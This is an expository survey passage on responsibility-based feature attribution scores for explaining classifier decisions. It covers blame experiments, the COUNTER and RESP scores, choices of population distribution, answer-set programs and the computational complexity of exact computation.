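Zultan and colleagues pointed out that people might produce much the same ratings by dividing a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. To separate the two explanations, they needed a team whose members had different roles, so they told 83 students in Jerusalem about four chefs in a cooking contest. A and B each make a starter, C makes the main dish and D makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. A second experiment, with 61 students in London, used the same structure for a computer game in which players click on a moving dot. The table shows the blame given to A, who always fails.

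| Who succeeds | A's score by the formula | A's equal share of the blame | Mean rating, chefs (7-point scale) | Mean rating, dot game (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | not tested | 6.95 |

A's blame fell when B succeeded, as the formula predicts and equal sharing does not. It rose when C and D both succeeded and A became decisive. When only C succeeded, A's blame did not change significantly in either experiment, although the formula predicts an increase.

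The row in which B succeeds is also relevant to the choice between definitions of a cause. In that row, A's failure has a contingency set only under the simple definition, with B made to fail and C and D made to succeed. Under the stricter versions and x-Resp, A scores 0, because C and D would have won the contest without A's help. Participants still blamed A a good deal. The simple definition may be closer to ordinary judgement, but participants may also have blamed A just for making a bad starter.

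When everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although the formula gives all four 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways in which each could have become decisive. For A, the only way is for C and D to succeed. For D, there are two, since C must succeed along with either A or B. They therefore replaced k in the formula with

N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each path that makes the player decisive, leaving out paths with superfluous changes. D has two paths of two changes each, so N is 1 and D scores 1/2, while A still scores 1/3. In the salsa team, Alice has three paths of one change each and scores 3/4, and her partners stay at 1/2.

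A third experiment tested the new model on 40 people in the United States. The team now won if D succeeded together with either C or both A and B. When all four failed, the original formula gave C and D a responsibility of 1/2 each, while the revised one raised D's to 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 20, participants gave D a mean blame rating of 19.25 and C 15.35, which supports the revision. They also blamed C less when B succeeded, which neither version predicts.

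Lagnado and colleagues then proposed that people also consider how important a player seemed before the game began, which they call criticality. In their simplest model, a player whose success is necessary has full criticality, and players who can replace one another share it equally. They asked another 40 participants to rate player A's responsibility in nine sets of four team results. Within the same team structure, ratings rose as A came closer to being decisive. The mean rating was 48 when two other changes were needed to make A decisive, 58 when one was needed, and 82 or more when A was already decisive. But when A was equally close to being decisive in two different teams, participants rated A as more responsible in the team where A was more critical. In one comparison, the ratings were 66 and 25.

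A weighted combination of criticality and the original formula had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for the formula alone. This is good evidence for criticality but weaker evidence for the formula, because criticality combined with the but-for test reached 0.89. The formula and the but-for test gave very similar predictions for the situations in the experiment. The researchers also fitted the weights to the same ratings they used to judge the models.

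In one comparison, participants ranked two cases in the opposite order from the formula. All four players failed in both teams, but one team needed a single success to win and the other needed four. The formula gives each player 1 in the first team, where any of them could have won the game alone, and 1/4 in the second. Participants held a player in the second team more responsible. If people judge loan applications in the same way, an applicant who supplied none of four documents would consider each one more important at a bank that requires all four than at a bank that accepts any one. The formula would give each document a higher score at the bank that accepts any one, because a single document would get her the loan there.

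## Scores for features with many values: COUNTER, RESP and the choice of population

Features such as age, income and place of origin can have dozens or hundreds of possible values. The degree of responsibility counts a switch to any of them as one change, so a single unusual value can give a feature the top score. Bertossi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who was refused a bank loan. A clerk searches the records of millions of earlier customers and finds one who got a loan and differed from Alice only in coming from Luxembourg. Alice's place of origin is therefore a counterfactual cause of the refusal and has degree 1. But it is a poor explanation, because the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from Alice only in place of origin.

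Bertossi and colleagues therefore average over all the values a feature can take, and give common values more weight than rare ones. To do this, they must model the population of entities, such as the people who apply to the bank for loans, as a probability distribution.

### COUNTER

The COUNTER score of a feature F is the expected drop in the label when F is redrawn at random and the other features keep their values:

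COUNTER(e\*, F) = L(e\*) − E[L(e) | e agrees with e\* on every feature except F]

Here e\* is the original entity and E is the average over the population. If e\* has label 1, COUNTER is the probability that the redrawn entity gets label 0. Suppose one customer in 1,000 comes from Luxembourg, whatever their other features, and no other origin would help Alice. Her place of origin then has a COUNTER score of 0.001.

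Suppose that in the loan example, where L = a AND (b OR c), half of all applicants have each mark, independently of the other two. For the customer with entity (1, 1, 1), redrawing the debt gives high debt half the time, and the bank refuses her again, and low debt the other half, and she gets the loan. COUNTER(a) is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Redrawing only the missed payment or only the inquiries never gets her the loan, so both score 0.

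### RESP

COUNTER overlooks the missed payment and the inquiries for the same reason as the but-for test, and the remedy is again to allow contingency sets. Let Γ be a set of other features and w a list of new values for them that leaves the label at 1, and let e′ be the entity after these changes. The RESP score of F for this choice of Γ and w is

RESP(e\*, F, Γ, w) = (L(e′) − E[L(e″) | e″ agrees with e′ on every feature except F]) / (1 + |Γ|)

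where |Γ| is the number of features in Γ. The numerator is the COUNTER score that F would have if e′ were the original entity.

To find the overall RESP score of F, the analyst starts with the empty contingency set, for which RESP equals COUNTER. If this value is not zero, it is the overall score. Otherwise, the analyst tries all sets of one feature, then all sets of two, and so on until some set gives a score above zero. The overall score is then the highest value among sets of that size.

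The empty set gives the missed payment a score of 0. With Γ = {c}, the analyst removes the inquiries, and the bank still refuses the customer. Redrawing the missed payment then gets her the loan half the time, so RESP(b) = 0.5/2 = 0.25.

| Feature value | Contingency set | Expected drop in the label | RESP | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (a) | empty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
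| Missed payment (b) | {c} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Many inquiries (c) | {b} | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/2 |

When features have more than two values, RESP can rank them differently from the degree of responsibility. John's age has degree 1, and his income, which matters only if he also lives in Brooklyn, has degree 1/2. Suppose there are 50 equally common ages and the bank would accept him only at 25. His age then has a RESP score of 1/50 = 0.02. If 40% of the population have an income that would get him the loan in Brooklyn, his income scores 0.4/2 = 0.2. RESP ranks income first, which seems right, since the bank would refuse John at almost any age.

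Some features, such as the amount of a card payment, have a different value in almost every record. The analyst must first group these values into ranges, called buckets. Bertossi and colleagues did this for a card-fraud dataset and found that the features with the highest RESP scores were much the same with 10 buckets per feature as with 500.

They add that the classifier may return a number, such as a probability of default, instead of 0 or 1. COUNTER still works well then, but RESP is much less useful. Almost any change to a feature will alter the number slightly, so the empty set nearly always gives a non-zero score and the search ends there.

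### What RESP averages and what it maximises

In the table, each RESP score is half the corresponding degree of responsibility, because half of the draws return the value that the customer already has. Bertossi states that the new value must differ from the original, but the average in his formula still includes the original value. This only halves every score if half of the applicants have each mark, but it can change the ranking in other populations. Suppose that 10% of applicants have low debt, 80% have no missed payment and 70% have few inquiries. The customer's debt then scores 0.1, her missed payment 0.8/2 = 0.4 and her inquiries 0.7/2 = 0.35. Her debt ranks last, although it is the only mark whose removal alone would get her the loan.

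It makes sense to discount Luxembourg for being rare, because the bank would still have refused Alice if she had come from many other places. But debt is a yes-or-no feature here, so low debt is the only alternative to high debt, however few people have it. If the analyst leaves the original value out of the draw, the three scores become 1, 1/2 and 1/2 in every population, the same as the plain degrees of responsibility. This supports Bertossi's advice to keep the plain formula for features with two values.

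RESP averages over the new values of the feature it scores, but takes the best available values for the features in the contingency set. One of the examples Bertossi uses to argue for averaging, adapted here to loans, shows the effect. Suppose a bank lends only to people who come from Luxembourg and have no missed payments. It refuses a customer from another country who has missed one. There are 100 equally common countries, and half of all customers have missed a payment.

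Both of her feature values have degree 1/2. Her country gets a RESP score of 0.01/2 = 0.005, which reflects how rarely a new country would help. To score the missed payment, however, the analyst may choose Luxembourg as the contingency, which gives 0.5/2 = 0.25. The missed payment had the same score at the first bank, although at this one having no missed payment helps only one customer in 100. The score would still be 0.25 if there were a million countries. This is the same problem as with the Luxembourg customer, but it now arises through the contingency set. If the analyst drew the country at random as well, the missed payment would score 0.01 × 0.5/2 = 0.0025.

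### A rare decisive value can lower the score

The rule that ends the search at the first non-zero score has an odd consequence, which follows from the definition. Suppose a bank sorts applicants by savings into 100 equally common bands and refuses anyone who has missed a payment or is in the lowest ten bands. One applicant is in band 5 and has missed a payment, while 80% of the population have no missed payments.

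Changing her savings alone never gets her the loan. If her missed payment is removed, the bank still refuses her because of her savings, but 90 of the 100 savings bands would then get her the loan. Her savings therefore get a score of 0.9/2 = 0.45. Her missed payment gets a score of 0.8/2 = 0.4 by the same method, with raising her savings to band 50 as the contingency.

The bank now adds an exception and lends to everyone in band 100, even those with a missed payment. Changing her savings alone can now reverse the decision, with probability 0.01, so the search ends at the empty set and her savings score 0.01 instead of 0.45. The missed payment still scores 0.4 and becomes the top reason for the refusal. The score for savings has fallen even though savings now matter more to the bank's decisions, because they can outweigh a missed payment.

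One record in the data can have the same effect, because Bertossi and colleagues take a feature's possible values from the dataset. If none of 10,000 records is in band 100, the analyst never tries that band, and the score for savings is about 0.45. A single record in that band lowers the score to 0.0001.

The example also shows that the link between the top score and the distance to reversal, which holds for x-Resp, can fail for RESP. One change is enough to get this applicant the loan, but she would have to change a different feature from the one with the top RESP score.

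In 2023 Bertossi restated the definition and kept the stopping rule. Once a contingency set gives a score above zero, the analyst compares it only with other sets of the same size. An alternative rule would take the highest score over contingency sets of every size. Both rules give the same plain degree of responsibility, because 1/(1 + k) is largest when k is smallest. They can differ only when the numerator can be a fraction. Under the alternative rule, the score for the applicant's savings would stay at 0.45 after the bank adds its exception.

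This alternative takes longer to compute, but the analyst doesn't always have to try every set. A set of k features can't give a score above 1/(1 + k). If the best score from sets of one feature is 0.45, the analyst can ignore larger sets because they can give at most 1/3. But if the best score so far is 0.01, sets of up to 98 features could still exceed it.

An easier precaution is to report the size of the contingency set and the expected drop separately, since an applicant would probably want to know how each contributed to the score. A RESP score of 0.25 can mean that changing the feature alone reverses the decision in a quarter of draws, or that changing it reverses the decision in half of draws after one other feature has been changed.

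### Product and empirical distributions

A bank has only a sample of the population, such as the data it used to train the classifier. Bertossi and colleagues consider two ways to turn this sample into a distribution.

The product distribution draws each feature independently, using the frequencies in the data:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(F₁ = x₁) × … × p(Fₙ = xₙ)

The product distribution gives some probability to every combination of feature values found in the data, even if no record contains that combination, but it ignores all correlations between features. The empirical distribution consists of the records themselves, at their observed frequencies. It preserves the correlations but gives probability zero to every entity that is not in the data.

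Suppose the first bank has records of ten earlier applicants.

| High debt (a) | Missed payment (b) | Many inquiries (c) | Label | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (granted) | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (granted) | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (granted) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (granted) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (denied) | 2 |

Six of the ten customers have low debt, seven have no missed payment and seven have few inquiries. For the customer with all three marks, debt scores 0.6 under the product distribution, and the missed payment and inquiries each score 0.7/2 = 0.35.

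Under the empirical distribution, the analyst can redraw her debt only from the two records that match her in the other two features. Both have high debt, so COUNTER(a) is 0, and the analyst next tries contingency sets of one feature. If the missed payment is removed, the bank still refuses her, and the one record with no missed payment and many inquiries has label 0. Her debt therefore scores (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the missed payment and for the inquiries. The debt no longer scores higher than the other features because nobody in the data had low debt together with a missed payment and many inquiries.

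### Why the empirical distribution needs large contingency sets

With three features, one contingent change was enough to find a matching record. Bertossi and colleagues prove that with many features, an entity chosen at random will usually need a very large contingency set. In their theorem, the dataset has N records, and |Dⱼ| is the number of possible values of feature j. The probability that any feature gets a non-zero RESP score with a contingency set of at most c features is no more than

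N × (1 + Σ|Dⱼ|)^(c+1) / Π|Dⱼ|

where Σ adds up the numbers of values over all features and Π multiplies them.

The proof counts the entities that are close enough to some record.

1. A non-zero score requires a record to average over. That record must agree with the entity on everything except the c or fewer features in the contingency set and the feature being scored. It therefore differs from the entity in at most c + 1 features.
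2. Take one record and one set J of features. The probability that a random entity agrees with the record on every feature outside J is the product of |Dⱼ| over the features in J, divided by the product over all features.
3. Adding these probabilities over all sets J with at most c + 1 features gives no more than (1 + Σ|Dⱼ|)^(c+1) / Π|Dⱼ|, because multiplying out the power produces every term of the sum at least once.
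4. There are N records, so the total probability is at most N times this amount.

For example, Bertossi and colleagues take 30 features with 10 values each, 10,000 records and contingency sets of up to 8 features. The formula gives 10⁴ × 301⁹ / 10³⁰, or about 2 in 10,000. The paper prints 2 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of ten, but the error doesn't affect its conclusion.

The bound is also far from tight. Of the 10³⁰ entities, about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ differ from a given record in nine features or fewer. With 10,000 records, the probability that a random entity is this close to any of them is at most 6 in 100 billion. The nearest record will typically differ from it in about 19 features, and an explanation that depends on changing 18 other features first is useless to a customer.

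However, the theorem assumes that all entities are equally likely, and real customers are much more alike. Suppose that 90% of customers share the same value for each of the 30 features, independently, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other nine values. On average, about 150 of the 10,000 records would then differ from a new customer in at most one feature. If some of these had the opposite label, contingency sets could be small. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the empirical distribution fails for every bank. An analyst can check whether it fails for a particular bank by measuring how far typical applicants are from the nearest records.

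Bertossi and colleagues concluded that the empirical distribution was impractical for RESP and used the product distribution in their experiment on credit data. For SHAP, an attribution score based on Shapley values, they used the empirical distribution, because computing exact scores under the product distribution was too hard. They called for more realistic distributions that are still easy to compute with.

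### Impossible combinations

The product distribution creates people who could not exist. Bertossi's 2023 paper gives the example of a married six-year-old. If 5% of the people in a dataset are children and half of all the people are married, the product distribution makes 2.5% of the population married children.

RESP can include such people when a redrawn feature takes a value that conflicts with the unchanged ones. It can also include them when the search for the best contingency selects an impossible combination, which happens whenever that combination gives the highest score. The empirical distribution avoids both problems, but only by excluding every combination missing from the data. In the ten records above, nobody has low debt along with both other marks, although such people surely exist. The analyst can't tell from the data alone whether a missing combination is impossible or just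 uncommon, and so needs some knowledge of the subject.

The simplest way to do this is to forbid changes to some features. A more precise way is to state which combinations of values are impossible. The effect of both can be seen on a small classifier that Bertossi uses as an example, which decides whether to play tennis from the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), the humidity (high or normal) and the wind (strong or weak). The answer is yes if the day is sunny with normal humidity, if it is overcast, or if it rains with a weak wind. The day in question is sunny with normal humidity and a weak wind, so the answer is yes (label 1). The table gives RESP scores under a uniform distribution, where every possible day is equally likely.

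| Restriction | Humidity | Outlook | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| wind off limits | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| no rain with strong wind | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Without any restriction, high humidity alone reverses the decision. The outlook matters only if the wind is strong, because rain would then stop the game, and its score is (1/3)/2 = 1/6. The wind matters only if it rains, and its score is (1/2)/2 = 1/4. If the wind cannot be changed, the outlook loses its only contingency set.

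The last row assumes a region where it never rains in a strong wind. Bertossi suggests conditioning the distribution on such a constraint, which gives entities that violate it probability zero and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. When the features are independent, the analyst therefore redraws a feature only from values compatible with the rest of the entity. On a windy day, the outlook can then be sunny or overcast, and the game goes ahead in both cases.

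The two methods give the same scores here, but a constraint excludes less than putting a feature off limits. It still allows the analyst to test a strong wind on a sunny day. In John's case, putting age off limits would remove it from the explanation. A constraint that his age cannot decrease would still allow the change from 18 to 25, so the bank could tell him to apply again in seven years.

### Listing the permitted changes with answer-set programs

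Bertossi implements such constraints with answer-set programs. These are logic programs that state what a solution must look like, and a general-purpose solver then finds every solution. Here, a solution is a changed entity whose label has reversed. The main rules are short:

- if the current version of the entity still has label 1, change one of its values to another possible value;
- if the version has label 0, stop and record which values differ from the original;
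- never return to the original entity.

The program can contain the classifier's own rules or call an external classifier, so it also works with a black box. When Bertossi ran it on the tennis example, it returned two versions, a sunny day with high humidity and a weak wind, and a rainy day with normal humidity and a strong wind. After he added one line to ban rain with a strong wind, it returned only the first. More rules can limit the solver to the versions with the fewest changes, which identify the features with the highest x-Resp.

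*Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2021) argues that this makes domain knowledge easier to add, since an analyst using an ordinary program would have to rewrite its code for each new constraint. The solver can also answer questions about the whole list of changed entities. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) gives the example of asking whether some minimal set of changes includes both the customer's city and her salary. The analyst can also ask which values stay the same in every version that reverses the decision.

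Constraints need care when the classifier stores one feature in several columns. Credit models often replace a risk estimate with a row of yes-or-no columns, one for each bucket. Bertossi's example has the buckets 0–63, 64–70, 71–75, 76–80 and 81 or more, so an estimate of 65 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). An analyst who treats the columns as separate features could change this to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which puts the estimate in two buckets. A constraint can ban such rows. But if it also bans rows with no bucket, a program that changes one column at a time can never change the bucket, because each single change leaves the row with either no bucket or two. The analyst can avoid this by treating a move between buckets as one change to one feature.

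Answer-set programs are better suited to x-Resp than to RESP. The solver lists changed entities, but RESP also requires averages over a probability distribution, which Bertossi says these systems usually can't compute. He suggests probabilistic versions as a possible solution. Constraints solve only part of the problem with the product distribution. They remove the married six-year-old, but among the combinations that remain, a feature's new value still doesn't depend on the others. A 19-year-old is as likely to be assigned an income of 200K as a 50-year-old, unless someone writes a rule against it.

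## What exact computation costs

An analyst can compute responsibility scores from a complete table of entities only if the classifier has few features, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the table's size. Other methods avoid the table for some classifiers, but there is strong evidence that no method is fast for all of them, even if the analyst can read the classifier's code.

That evidence comes from complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete.

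### A classifier made from a graph

Suppose a bank has a list of pairs of warning marks and refuses anyone who has both marks in at least one pair. The list is a graph, with the marks as vertices and the pairs as edges. The label is 1, meaning refusal, if both endpoints of some edge have the value 1. Suppose an applicant has every mark, so every value in her entity is 1.

Removing a set of marks gets her the loan exactly when the set includes at least one mark from every pair. A set of vertices that touches every edge is a vertex cover, so her change sets are the vertex covers of the graph. Her distance to reversal, d, is the size of the smallest one. The top x-Resp is always 1/d, so calculating it also gives the size of the smallest vertex cover. Finding that size is NP-hard, so calculating the top score is NP-hard too.

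For example, suppose there are six marks, with the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 5–6. The smallest vertex covers are {1, 5} and {1, 6}, so marks 1, 5 and 6 each score 1/2. Removing mark 2 makes a difference only if mark 1 stays. Marks 3 and 4 must then be removed too, along with either 5 or 6, so the smallest minimal change sets that contain mark 2 have four members, and mark 2 scores 1/4.

Calculating the score of one chosen feature is just as hard. We can show this by adding two marks, u and w, that form a pair only with each other. The smallest minimal change set containing u consists of u and a smallest vertex cover of the old graph, of size d. So u scores 1/(1 + d), from which we can calculate d.

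This proof doesn't depend on which definition of a cause we choose, because removing a mark can never harm this applicant and so all the definitions agree. It doesn't depend on restricted access either, since the list of pairs is the bank's entire program.

### The reduction from database queries

Bertossi published a different hardness proof in his paper on answer-set programs. It starts from the database result that, for some queries, deciding whether a record's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete. He gives each record a binary feature that is 1 while the record is present. All of the entity's features are 1, and the classifier returns 1 if the query is true of the records that remain. Deleting a record then corresponds to changing its feature to 0, and the record's responsibility equals the feature's x-Resp.

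The two proofs are similar. In Bertossi's example query about links between marked items, the links are edges and the marks show which vertices are on. An analyst may delete links there as well as marks, but deleting the mark at one end of a link disables that link and perhaps others, so the smallest successful deletion is still the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

The proofs measure the size of the problem differently. Bertossi's theorem uses the size of the entity plus the size of the population. With n yes-or-no features, the population has 2ⁿ entities, so a method whose running time may grow in proportion to the population can try them all. Taken literally, this measure is therefore too generous. Bertossi's construction supports the more useful statement that the difficulty grows with the number of features. The graph proof gives that statement directly.

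In his 2023 survey, Bertossi describes a record's responsibility in terms of the smallest vertex cover that contains the record, where each edge is a group of records that together make the query true. A group may have more than two members. This gives the right score only if the cover is also minimal, meaning that no record can be removed from it without leaving some edge uncovered. In the example with six marks, mark 2 belongs to the vertex cover {1, 2, 5}, which would suggest a score of 1/3. But that set is still a cover without mark 2, and mark 2's real score is 1/4.

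### How the definition changes the difficulty

Under the simple definition of a contingency set, deciding whether a feature's responsibility is at least 1/(1 + k) is in NP, because two runs of the classifier are enough to check a proposed contingency set of at most k features with their new values. Together with the graph proof of NP-hardness, this makes the problem NP-complete.

Even deciding whether a feature value is a cause at all is NP-complete under this definition. Take any logical formula φ over the other features, and let

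L = F OR NOT φ

with F at 1 in the entity. The label is 1 whatever the other features are, as long as F stays at 1. Switching F off turns the label to 0 only in entities where φ is true. So F has a contingency set exactly when some combination of values makes φ true, and finding out whether there is one is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

The stricter definitions can make the question harder. To show that F belongs to a minimal change set, an analyst must also rule out every proper subset, and a set of 20 features has about a million of them. Questions of the form "is there a set such that every smaller set fails?" belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer could check quickly if it could also get instant answers to any question in NP. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP.

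Research on logical explanations establishes how hard the question can be in the worst case. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the label, whatever values the others take, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can reverse the label if they are free to vary, which makes it the same as a minimal change set. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the known result that the relevant features are exactly those that occur in some contrastive explanation. A feature is therefore relevant exactly when its x-Resp is above 0. For the loan customer with all three marks, the abductive explanations are {a, b} and {a, c}, and the minimal change sets are {a} and {b, c}, so all three features appear in both lists.

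Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) report in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that deciding relevancy is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers in disjunctive normal form. Such a classifier returns 1 if every condition in at least one of several lists holds. Under the simple definition, the question is in NP for the same classifiers. The more accurate notion of a cause in x-Resp may therefore require a harder computation. The same is true of the 2005 Halpern-Pearl version for yes-or-no features, where it selects the same feature values as x-Resp.

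This extra difficulty affects only the lower scores. A change set with the fewest features is always minimal, so there is no need to check its subsets. Deciding whether the top score is at least 1/k is in NP under every definition, with a change set of at most k features as the certificate.

### Sufficient responsibility for images

Chockler and colleagues use a related score for images. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when a fixed masking value replaces all the other pixels. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. In the loan example, if masking sets a feature to 0, the explanations of the refusal are {a, b} and {a, c}, so each mark has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2.

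They prove that this is the degree of responsibility under the 2015 definition with a different starting point, if the fully masked image has a different label. Here the entity is the masked image, each change reveals a pixel, and the explanations are the minimal sets of changes.

Checking whether a single pixel is an explanation by itself is easy because it takes only two runs of the classifier, one with only that pixel visible and one with nothing visible. Halpern showed that the corresponding question about a single variable in general causal models is NP-complete. Much of that difficulty comes from choosing which other variables to hold at their actual values, a choice that doesn't arise when a classifier's inputs are independent.

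For larger sets, Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, that evidence is either a run showing that the set itself fails to keep the label or a smaller set that also keeps it. Confirming a "yes" requires ruling out every smaller set. The proof takes an arbitrary formula φ and builds a classifier that returns the original label if either φ is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. The complete set of pixels is then an explanation exactly when no combination of values makes φ true, and recognising such formulas is the standard co-NP-complete problem.

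They also state that computing the degree of sufficient responsibility is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. The F means that the answer is a number rather than a yes or no. Problems in this class can be solved in polynomial time with an NP oracle, using a number of queries that grows at most logarithmically with the input's size. The natural method is binary search. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first query checks whether some set of at most 25,088 pixels keeps the label. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about 16 queries are enough to find the size of the smallest set that keeps the label.

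The proof of this result covers the size of the smallest explanation, and therefore the highest score of any pixel, but not the score of each pixel. Its binary search is over explanation size and never requires an explanation to include a particular pixel. The hardness proof starts from the problem of making a formula true with as few variables as possible set to 1, which also concerns only the smallest set.

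To score a pixel outside the smallest explanations, the program must instead determine whether some minimal set contains it. This is the relevancy question again, with the masked image as the entity, and it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard because Chockler and colleagues allow the classifier to be any Boolean formula. If the theorem covered every pixel's score, Σ₂ᵖ problems would be no harder than a few queries to an NP oracle, contrary to what most complexity theorists believe.

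Databases don't have this problem. Bertossi's survey reports that computing the responsibility of a given record is complete for the same class, FP^NP[log n]. Once the queries he considers become false, deleting more records can never make them true again, so checking that a change set is minimal only requires restoring its members one at a time. A set of 20 members takes 20 checks instead of about a million, and a binary search works for each record separately. Image classifiers lack this guarantee because revealing more of a picture can change the label and then change it back. Chockler and colleagues take these results to justify approximating the scores with ReX.

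### The number of runs a black box requires

All of these results would hold even if the analyst could read the classifier's program, but they rest on unproven assumptions about NP. Black-box access imposes a further limit that holds without those assumptions.

Suppose an analyst wants to certify that no change of up to k yes-or-no features reverses a label. She has tried every such change except one, and the classifier has returned 1 each time. One classifier that fits her results returns 1 for every entity. Another returns 0 for the untested entity and 1 for all the others. Nothing she has seen distinguishes them, so she must try the last change too. The number of runs is therefore the number of possible changes:

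C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of n. For 23 features and k = 3, this is 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,047.

| Largest change to rule out | Runs with 23 features | Runs with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 23 | 100 |
| 2 features | 276 | 5,050 |
| 3 features | 2,047 | 166,750 |
| 4 features | 10,902 | 4,087,975 |
| 5 features | 44,551 | 79,375,495 |

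At a thousand runs per second, the last entry would take about 22 hours for one applicant. Features with more values require more runs, because the analyst has to try each new value. If each of the 23 features had ten possible values, ruling out changes of up to three features would take 1,311,759 runs. There are more than 1.2 billion ways to mask two pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

Testing a random sample of changes doesn't avoid the limit. If only one change reverses the label and the analyst tries half of the possible changes at random, she has a 50% chance of missing it.

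Putting an upper bound on a feature's score takes fewer runs than computing it exactly. To show that one of 23 features has no contingency set of up to two other features, an analyst must change that feature alone, with each of the other 22, and with each of the 231 pairs of them. This takes 254 runs if the classifier keeps returning 1. Under the simple definition, confirming a lower bound takes only two runs once someone has found a contingency set.

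### What remains tractable

With a fixed limit on how many features can be changed, the number of classifier runs grows only polynomially with the total number of features. Doubling the total multiplies the runs by roughly eight if the limit is three, and by roughly 32 if it is five. Bertossi and colleagues used a limit in their experiments, although doing so leaves some decisions unexplained.

Knowing the form of the rules can help much more. If an analyst knows that a bank refuses applicants because of pairs of marks, she can find such a pair by removing marks one at a time and restoring any whose removal would get the applicant the loan. Two marks remain, and every change set must include at least one of them. She tries changing each in turn and repeats the search. To find out whether three changes are enough among 23 marks, she needs fewer than 200 runs instead of 2,047. The number of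 branches in the search doubles with each further change she allows, but it doesn't depend on the number of marks. Bertossi reports a similar result for databases, where the threshold problem is "fixed-parameter tractable", which means that the explosive part of the running time depends on the threshold and not on the size of the database.

If the analyst can see the whole model, some kinds of classifier are easy. For a decision tree, she can calculate every x-Resp score exactly:

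1. For each leaf with the opposite label, list the features whose values in the entity conflict with the path to that leaf.
2. Delete any list that contains another list.
3. The remaining lists are the minimal change sets, and the scores follow from their sizes.

A tree for the first bank's rule might test debt, then missed payments, then inquiries. It grants the loan at two leaves, one for low debt and one for high debt with no missed payments or inquiries. For the customer with all three marks, the lists are {a} and {b, c}, which give the same scores as before: 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

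In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study the smallest change to a model's yes-or-no inputs that reverses its classification. They prove that this change can be found in polynomial time for free binary decision diagrams and perceptrons, but that deciding whether a change of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

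A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may merge, but no path tests the same feature twice. The analyst can work upwards from the leaves and compute, for each node, the fewest changes needed to reach the opposite label from there. Following the entity's actual value requires no change and taking the other branch requires one, so she keeps the branch with the smaller total.

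A perceptron adds up a weight for each feature that is on and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with 12 or more penalty points, and an applicant has four marks worth 9, 7, 6 and 4. Removing the largest brings her from 26 points to 17, and removing the next brings her to 10, so two changes are enough and the top responsibility score is 1/2. Changing the features with the largest effects first always requires the fewest changes.

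A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with at least one layer of units between input and output. It can represent the bank with pairs of marks with one such unit per pair, which outputs 1 if both marks are present and 0 otherwise. The output unit returns 1 if these units' outputs sum to at least 1. The vertex-cover problem can therefore arise with only one intermediate layer.

For free binary decision diagrams, an analyst can quickly find the features with the highest x-Resp but may be unable to tell whether another feature has any responsibility at all, because relevancy is NP-hard, as Huang and colleagues prove. The same problem arises with perceptrons. If all the weights are whole numbers, a mark worth one point matters only if removing some of the other marks can leave the applicant exactly at the threshold. Checking this means deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add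 up to an exact total, which is NP-complete if the numbers can be very large.

| Classifier | Finding the top score | Deciding whether a given feature scores above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Perceptron | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifier | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

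A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the output. The bank with pairs of marks is monotonic, which is why the top score is already hard to compute there. For the last row, Huang and colleagues show that the relevancy question for neural networks is in Σ₂ᵖ. The question is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, because a network can represent any classifier in disjunctive normal form by using one unit for each list of conditions.

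*Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers the largest number of features that can change while the label stays the same. It finds that computing this is as hard as computing the smallest change that reverses the label, for each of Barceló and colleagues' three kinds of model. Barceló and colleagues treat differences in difficulty between kinds of model as a measure of how interpretable each kind is, though they don't claim that it is the right measure. A perceptron with thousands of inputs might still be hard for a person to follow.

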